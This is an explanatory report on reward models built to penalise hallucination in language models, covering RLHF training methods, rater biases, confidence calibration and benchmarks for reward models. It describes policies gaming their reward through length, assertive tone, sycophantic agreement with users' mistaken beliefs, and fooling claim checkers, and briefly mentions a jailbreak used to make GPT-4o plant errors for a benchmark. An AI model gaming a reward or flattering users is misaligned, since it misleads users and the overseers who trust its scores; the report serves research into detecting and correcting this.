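# Reward models that penalise hallucination in language models: design, training and evaluation

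## What a reward model does and what counts as a hallucination

A reward model is a model trained to take a question and an answer and return a single number that scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores late in a language model's training, after it has learned general knowledge from large amounts of text. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

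Most reward models learn from human preferences, and people often like confident, well-written answers that are wrong. A reward model trained on such preferences does little to discourage hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false or unsupported things as fact. Researchers have therefore tried to build reward models that give lower scores to answers containing false statements.

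### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train a model on roughly ten thousand written examples, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then ask people to judge which of several answers to a prompt is better. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a better (chosen) answer and a worse (rejected) answer to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these pairs. In the last stage, the policy (the model being trained) answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. This cycle repeats many times.

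The score is only part of what the policy trains on. Left to chase the score alone, a policy can drift into repeated text, odd symbols or switches between languages, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average of [ score − β × log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) ]

Here π is the probability the policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which β was 0.05. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and training has made each token 5% more likely. The logarithms add up to about 19.5, and the penalty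 is about one point of score. Small changes to every word of a long answer can therefore add up to a large penalty, while changing one wrong date adds almost nothing. The penalty preserves the policy's general manner but depends little on whether its facts are right. Lambert adds that many recent training set-ups for reasoning models omit it.

### From preferences to a score

To turn "this answer is better than that one" into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

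P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The scores rank answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 does not mean that an answer is "mostly true".

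Training minimises the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the labels:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number after reading the whole answer. If the human label agrees with the ranking in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the person preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step lowers A's score and raises B's. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so when a labeller picks the false answer of a pair, training raises its score just as it would for a true one.

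Some variants matter for hallucination. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model gives one score to the finished text. Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade or compare answers. They can also compute the reward by a fixed rule, such as checking whether an arithmetic answer matches the correct one.

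### Four ways to use the score

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use a reward model. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Researchers like this method for testing reward models because it takes little compute and doesn't involve training the language model, which can go wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs directly. The trick is algebraic. The policy that does best on the penalised objective has an exact form: its probability for an answer is π₀(answer) × exp(score/β), divided by a constant Z for the prompt. Turn that around and the score becomes

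r(answer) = β × log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) + β × log Z

Both answers in a pair share the same Z, so it cancels when the two scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula. The remaining loss contains only the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and the starting model. Because this loss depends on the gap between the two scores, training can make even the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Basic DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on pairs collected beforehand. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake during training, no pair exists to correct it.

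Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, is an online method, meaning that the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. The difference between actual and expected reward is called the advantage, and PPO makes tokens more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO also limits each update. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the answer.

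Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps PPO's limit but drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Dropping the value function saves memory, but each answer is now judged only relative to the others in its group. An answer with three false claims gets a positive advantage if the others have five, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all the answers score the same.

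### Factuality and faithfulness

The word hallucination covers two kinds of error, and a reward that catches one can miss the other.

Factuality is how well an answer agrees with the facts. In a test that Malik and colleagues built for reward models, one prompt asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One wrong answer says both Test teams play "a minimum of four innings each", although a side bats at most twice. Another describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which does not exist. Errors like these are often buried in answers that otherwise look sound.

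Faithfulness means that an answer, or a step in its reasoning, agrees with the documents supplied to the model. For example, a user might paste in a company's annual report, which states that profit fell by 4% but gives no cause, and ask for a summary. If the summary attributes the fall to higher energy prices, it is unfaithful because nothing in the report supports that claim, even if energy prices were the cause.

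Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can conflict. Suppose a supplied school handout gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C. An answer that repeats this figure is faithful to the handout but false, while an answer of 100 °C is true but unfaithful. The first answer scores higher if the reward is based on agreement with the handout, and the second scores higher if it is based on agreement with an encyclopaedia. Anyone designing a reward against hallucination therefore has to choose between rewarding faithfulness and rewarding accuracy, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

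A hallucination is any content stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A model that abstains by replying "I don't know" has not hallucinated, and neither has one that omits something, even something important. This makes a reward harder to design, because a policy can avoid false statements by abstaining or omitting information without becoming any better informed.

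### Why truth is harder to score than a sum

Reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks where answers are easy to check. A program can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the one correct answer, or run tests on a piece of code. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these tasks with open-ended ones, which have many acceptable answers that no simple program can verify. To check an open-ended reply for hallucination, a judge has to use its own knowledge and a search engine, and one reply may contain several claims (short statements that can be checked separately). Training requires checking a great many replies, so the work grows quickly.

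Malik and colleagues labelled the mathematical and factual answers in their test differently. For mathematics, they took the answer on which most solutions agreed, then verified every item by hand because software often misreads the final answer. For factual questions from real users, they had no answer key, so they asked two language models to judge each answer independently, kept a label only when both agreed, and spot-checked the results. This procedure is sensible, but if both judges share a false belief, the label will be wrong and the method will not reveal the error.

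Even if every claim were checked perfectly, the designer would still have to choose how to combine the verdicts into one score, a choice that doesn't arise in grading mathematics. Suppose one reply makes 20 claims, of which 18 are right, and another makes two, both right. The short reply scores higher on factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with 100% against 90%. The long one scores higher on detail level, the number of supported claims, with 18 against 2. Most people with a serious question would want the long reply, though probably not if one of its two errors concerned the dose of a drug.

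With a learned reward model, developers don't have to pay for a careful label on every answer. They pay for labels on a limited set, train a model to imitate them, and then use it to score millions of answers cheaply. Prasad and colleagues point out that a large and flexible reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many different ways. Some of these track truth, while others track something that accompanied it in the training data, such as a careful tone or a familiar topic, and developers can't tell them apart on the labelled set.

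### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert describes policies that learn to write long, confident-sounding replies, which score well but help the user no more than before. If labellers tended to pick such replies, the reward model learned to favour them, and the policy could raise its score more easily by sounding confident than by being accurate.

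Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score very well on new prompts. The reward itself is flawed, so more prompts of the same kind will not fix the problem. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model. The policy's scores on both models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The experiment probably understates the problem, because both models learned from the same kind of labels and would share any bias the labellers had.

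A rising reward curve is weak evidence that a model hallucinates less. Researchers need to measure errors with something other than the scorer that supplied the reward, and also check answer length and refusal rate.

### What each kind of study can show

Studies of human raters test whether truth, length or tone affects which of two answers people choose. They can show biases in preference labels, but not how much of a bias passes into the reward model and then the policy, because each stage can weaken or amplify it. Raters also disagree with one another. Because of this disagreement, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the maximum accuracy on two widely used sets of preference labels at between 60% and 70%. A reward model that matches such labels two times in three may therefore be about as good as those labels allow.

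Tests on labelled answers don't depend on taste, because researchers already know which answers are right and count how often the reward model scores the right one highest. The tests take little enough compute to run on a hundred reward models, and they measure the reward model on its own. A high score is good grounds for using a reward model to pick answers, but rather weak grounds for training with it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection, with 16 answers per prompt, and compared the results with the models' scores on labelled answers. The correlation averaged 0.87 over seven tasks, though it was weaker on PopQA, the task closest to plain factual recall. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Those with very low scores produced poor policies, but above a middling score the policies differed very little, and some top scorers did badly because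 they came from a different base model than the policy.

Mathematical analysis shows which policy a given reward favours. Its conclusions are certain if the assumptions hold, and they can expose a badly designed reward before anyone spends money on training. But they usually describe the optimal policy, as the derivation of DPO does, and a real training run stops well short of that. A proof therefore shows which behaviour the reward encourages, but gives little indication of how far training will move the model towards it.

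Training experiments test most directly whether a new reward reduces hallucination. Researchers train one policy with the reward and one without, then count the false statements each makes. If the same claim checker (an automatic pipeline that extracts claims and looks for evidence) supplies the reward and does the final measuring, a policy that has learned to fool the checker appears to hallucinate less. Many of these experiments also use small models and a single run.

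Developers' reports cover the largest models and sometimes real use, which academic groups can seldom study. But a company changes its data, model and training stages between releases, so a fall in the hallucination rate may have nothing to do with the reward. Lambert also notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them. Companies also choose which figures to publish.

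Independent reproductions are the best check on all of this. Lambert warns that results in this field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", so a gain that a second team obtains with its own code deserves much more trust than one reported in a single paper. A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have been luck or the second team may have missed a setting that was left out of the first paper.

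## Studies of human raters and of the preferences they teach

A preference label gives a reward model some information about which answer was true if the rater knew the subject or looked things up, but very little if the rater skimmed both answers and picked the one that read better.

### How much a factual error costs

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, divided the annotation between two groups of paid crowdworkers. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked whether each answer contained each of ten kinds of error, including refusal, repetition, factual error and inconsistency with the request (a faithfulness failure, in this report's terms). The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The 900 answers came from four language models and the datasets' reference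 texts, and the raters made 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

The researchers then used lasso regression, which gives unhelpful predictors zero weight, to predict the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights, each representing the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Training on scores like these would push a policy towards answering when it doesn't know, although refusing a reasonable request is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

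The small weight on factual errors could mean that raters noticed them but didn't much care, or that they missed them. Agreement between raters suggests that missed errors explain at least part of the effect. On Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement expected by chance, raters scored 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factual error. Noisy labels shrink a regression weight, so the gap between the weights for refusal and factual error probably overstates how little raters care about facts. The 0.64 also doesn't show that the raters' labels were correct, because raters who miss the same error still count as agreeing.

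Some of the quality checks paired an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression of these answers seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

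### The effect of an assertive tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 new answers and 7,200 annotations. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 answers themselves, as an estimate of the true error rate. With refusals left out, the shares of answers marked as factually wrong were:

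| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers grew more assertive in tone, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors, while the researchers found more. The crowdworkers marked errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones.

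These figures are rough. The 300 answers were split among five styles, about 60 each, so the researchers' rates for cautious and assertive answers rest on roughly six and fourteen errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. And because they used the raters' most common verdict on each answer, an error that only one rater in four caught would not appear in the crowd's total. Still, the gap between 4.3% and 20.3% for ordinary answers is too wide to be due to chance.

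A third group of raters scored how assertive each answer was, and these scores correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. The researchers say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings, because people may also perceive better answers as more confident. Their evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive is weaker. Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained by online reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Command had a different kind of preference training, but the models also differ in size, data and maker, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

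### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with what the user already believes. A language model's tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy, and it leads to false statements when the user is wrong about a fact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a logistic regression used those comparisons to predict which answer the human chose. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs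 was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

When a user is mistaken, a reward model can favour an answer that agrees with the user over a true one. Researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

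This was close to a worst case. The team had used a related reward model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, and a bare correction may score lower just because it explains nothing. The "hardest" misconceptions were also the ones that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have lacked the knowledge to spot them. The cause makes little difference to training, because the false answer scores higher either way.

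The team used best-of-N selection to test how often the Claude 2 reward model chose a truthful answer when one was available. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception, and used a scorer to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because none of the samples was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model did so about 75% of the time, so it failed to select an available truthful answer for about half of these misconceptions.

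A recent re-examination suggests that raters are less to blame than they had seemed for teaching models to agree with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from annotators in five countries. In Anthropic's data, this gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is right. On mistaken claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators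 leaned slightly against it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could arise even if raters make few errors. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters correctly choose answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. It would then also give high scores to answers that agree with false claims. Correcting individual labels would not remove this pattern.

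### Stated confidence

In the tone experiment, assertive answers also differed from cautious ones in length and content. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. The answers came from Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, and each copy had an added line giving its confidence as a random number, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair.

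They proposed two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four texts, the chosen and the rejected answer with high and with low confidence, and the new loss is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the score of confidence attached to chosen answers and lowers it for rejected ones.

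PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

High stated confidence raises the reward for answers that score above the running average of recent scores and lowers it for those that score below. Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 receives a reward of 0.1 if the stated confidence is 0.9, and 0.9 if it is 0.1.

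Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with both methods and tested them on six question sets. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Both methods generally lowered this error without reducing accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower and its accuracy 2.73 points higher when trained with PPO-M than with PPO using the uncorrected reward model.

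Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both inexpensive but leaves them relying on substitutes for correctness. PPO-M treats the answer that raters chose as the right one, and PPO-C treats any answer that scored above average as right. A persuasive false answer can therefore still earn extra reward for sounding sure. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley–Terry scores only rank answers to the same prompt. If all the answers to a question happen to score high, PPO-C will reward confidence in every one of them.

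### Whether the raters or the training are to blame

The experiments so far leave open how much of the bias comes from the raters and how much the reward model adds while learning from them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human judgements with reward model scores on the same pairs of answers. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version back to a plain one, so that GPT-4o had written both texts and they differed mainly in the feature. Each feature had 100 such pairs, with three human judgements per pair. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

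On average, people slightly disfavoured responses with these features (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36). Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they did so more than half the time. With 100 pairs, a single correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one feature.

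The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one did. These small preferences may reflect other merits of those answers, but the reward model can learn a much stronger preference from them. In that case, more labels of the same kind would help little.

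Vagueness matters most for hallucination because a vague claim, such as "exercise supports health", is less likely to be false than a specific one about what exercise does to visceral fat. A reward that favours vague answers could therefore reduce false statements while making the answers less useful. These pairs don't test truth directly, though, because the rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged.

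To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model further on the edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

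### What happens after one bias is removed

Correcting a reward model also changes what the policy learns to exploit next. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with a penalty on length, a common remedy for reward models that favour long answers:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ set to 8, dropping a 20-token caveat raises an answer's score by 1.6 points, which corresponds to an 83% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Caveats are easy to cut, and cutting them makes an answer sound surer.

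The team ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended. Over the same range, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. The runs without a penalty stayed at the starting model's level on confidence and TriviaQA, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

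The researchers think optimisation shifted from making answers longer to making them more confident. That fits the rise in confidence, but this rise is small and the loss of accuracy is large. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work towards the right fact, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also used only one small policy and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that reward-model benchmarks alone cannot establish whether such a correction will improve a policy. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting policies. Every score computed on the test answers is identical in all four, even if the true quality of each answer is known. Yet after training, one policy has improved without gaining a new bias, one has improved but gained a new bias, one has replaced the old bias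 with another and not improved, and one has got worse. The remedy is to compare the answers that policies give after training with and without the correction, and to track other features as well as the one being corrected. The team surveyed 30 published corrections, and none of the reports included enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved to another feature. Rewards against hallucination are open to the same problem, so stated confidence and agreement with the user should be checked as well as length and refusals.

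### Better instructions, experts and access to sources

There is only indirect evidence on whether more skilled raters with more time would produce better labels. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still marked only 4.3% of ordinary answers as wrong, while the researchers marked 20.3%. The instruction was evidently not enough, and pay may explain why. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median rate was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers against a whole list of error types. A rater with half an hour and a reason to be careful might do far better.

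Instructions had some effect. The overall scores from raters who marked errors using a checklist followed the marked errors more closely than did the scores from raters who had never seen it. A checklist can make raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it can't help with the errors they miss, and they missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

The researchers' own checks suggest that careful readers find several times as many errors, though the researchers were few and knew the hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues kept their crowdworkers off the internet to see how non-experts cope alone. Five people judged each pair, and they tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference for agreement in Community Alignment is small, which is also encouraging, but its prompts and answers differ from those in the other datasets, so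 the choice of annotators may not be the reason. None of these studies gave the same answers to raters with and without sources, or to experts and amateurs under equal conditions, which is the comparison needed to support the reply. Researchers have also tried giving the evidence to the reward model instead of the raters.

Replacing the raters with language models doesn't avoid the problem. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the same kind of rewritten pairs, the models picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

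## Tests of reward models on answers with known errors

Reward models trained on biased preference labels may miss false statements. To measure how often they do, researchers build test items that each contain a prompt, one correct answer and one or more wrong answers. A reward model's accuracy is the share of items in which it scores the correct answer highest. Random scoring would give an accuracy of 50% with one wrong answer per prompt, or 25% with three.

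A reward model gets credit for scoring the correct answer above the wrong one, regardless of the margin. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5, even though a slightly longer version of the wrong answer could easily overturn the smaller lead.

### From pairs to one answer against three

RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. Its pairs of answers cover chat, reasoning and safety, but no part is devoted to factual errors. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected that such tests often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style, without detecting any errors.

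They therefore had one model, GPT-4o, write both answers. For the chat part of their benchmark, GPT-4o answered 519 prompts that require world knowledge. The team then used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to override a model's training) to make it insert factual errors into its own answers. Human annotators checked that each original was correct and that the altered copy contained an error, and they dropped the prompt if either check failed. The paper reports 183 surviving items in its text but 129 in its table of statistics.

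In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The wrong answer scored 4.66 with an added closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

To test the effect of style, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write every answer in three forms: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both answers have the same style in three "normal" comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer does in three "hard" ones.

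Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest of nearly 40 models. Across chat, mathematics, code and safety, its accuracy was 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. On chat alone it averaged 69.5%, while Nvidia's Nemotron-340B reward model, with over forty times as many parameters, reached only 71.2%.

Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep an answer's length from affecting its correctness score. However, the correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so a reward model's "correctness" score evidently doesn't always measure whether an answer is true.

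In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues test whether a reward model scores one correct answer above three wrong ones. This is harder than a comparison with one wrong answer, even if the errors are no subtler. A model that ranks the correct answer above a single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, and the change of format probably explains some of the drop. About 70% of the prompts came from previously unpublished real conversations, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data.

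Another part of the benchmark covers questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model's result on this part also depends on whether the gap in its scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it scores "green" 2 points above "red", but "red" only 0.5 points above "brown", which is wrong. A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to say "green" instead of "red" than to say "red" instead of "brown".

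### The factuality part of RewardBench 2

The factuality part has 475 prompts. Nine language models answered them, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues built each item from one accurate and three inaccurate answers. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four, and discarded the items on which its choice differed from GPT-4o's label, around 30% of the total.

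The labels therefore come from language models rather than people. Agreement between the two models suggests that the chosen answer is better than the other three, but it may still contain errors. Discarding cases where they disagreed probably also removed many of the subtlest errors, because the models are most likely to differ on those.

Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, which a language model made without being told to. Planted errors seem easier to spot. The final set mixes the two kinds, with somewhat more planted errors, because natural errors alone would have left too few items. A policy in training makes natural errors, so these accuracies may overstate how many of its mistakes a reward model would catch. Accuracies on RM-Bench's chat part may overstate this even more, because all the errors there are planted.

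The table shows some of the published scores.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 73.3 | 75.4 |
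| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4 | 77.7 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. With 475 items, each factuality score has a margin of error of three or four points, so the top two are too close to rank. The gap between the small Skywork model and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too wide to be due to chance. This is surprising because Gemini almost certainly encodes more facts.

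The team kept only items where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate. Yet when they tested it as a judge, it agreed with those labels only 73.3% of the time. It had first been told to pick the most accurate answer, whereas in the test it was told to pick the best answer or rate how good each one was. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the change in instructions, or inconsistency between runs, more than ignorance of the facts. If the change in instructions did contribute, a developer who wants a judge to penalise hallucination should instruct it to assess accuracy specifically.

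Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, comparing two preference datasets on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on the Tulu dataset gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher than training on Skywork, while Skywork was better for safety and for keeping to the topic. Part of Tulu's advantage may be circular, because GPT-4o supplied its preference labels and also helped to label the benchmark. With both datasets combined, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about seven points.

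### Answers based on retrieved documents

The errors discussed so far have been about facts in the world. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also covers faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that a search system has found. The team tested 45 reward models and judges on the benchmark's 1,485 preference pairs.

The prompts include long documents, which are slow for people to read, so four commercial language models rated the answers for correctness, faithfulness, quality of citation and other features. Jin and colleagues removed answers with inconsistent ratings. They compared the resulting preferences with human annotations and found an average correlation of 0.84, with lower correlations for citations (0.78) and for questions that require combining several documents (0.74). This human check is more substantial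 than the spot checks behind RewardBench 2's factuality labels.

The citation part tests whether each sentence cites the right source, with no citations missing or superfluous. The best overall scorer, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was right on 78.3% of all pairs but only 68.1% of the citation pairs. The highest citation score among the leading models was 76.5%, and GPT-4o scored 64.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so a reward based on these models would often favour the answer with worse citations.

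Results were better on the abstention part, where the documents don't contain enough information and the preferred answer declines to reply or asks for more information instead of inventing something. Two 70-billion-parameter reward models chose that answer 84.8% of the time, although GPT-4o mini was close to chance at 51.8%. The 84.8% is encouraging because human raters marked refusals down heavily in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. But since every question in this part lacks sufficient evidence, a reward model that always favoured abstention would also do well. The score doesn't measure whether a reward model would penalise a policy for abstaining when the documents contain the answer.

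Another part of the benchmark uses false documents written by GPT-4o, and the preferred answer is the one that keeps to the real facts. The best scores on this part were about 85%. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the preferred answer is faithful to the documents, so a reward model has to distinguish false documents from accurate ones to do well on both. A developer who wants strict faithfulness to a supplied text, such as a contract, would have to reverse the labels in the false-document part.

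### Long answers

Errors are easier to miss in long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers of at least 200 tokens, most of them much longer. The chosen answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the rejected ones about 2,700. The prompts cover open questions, questions to be answered from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria it had written for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen answer was better than each of three rejected ones.

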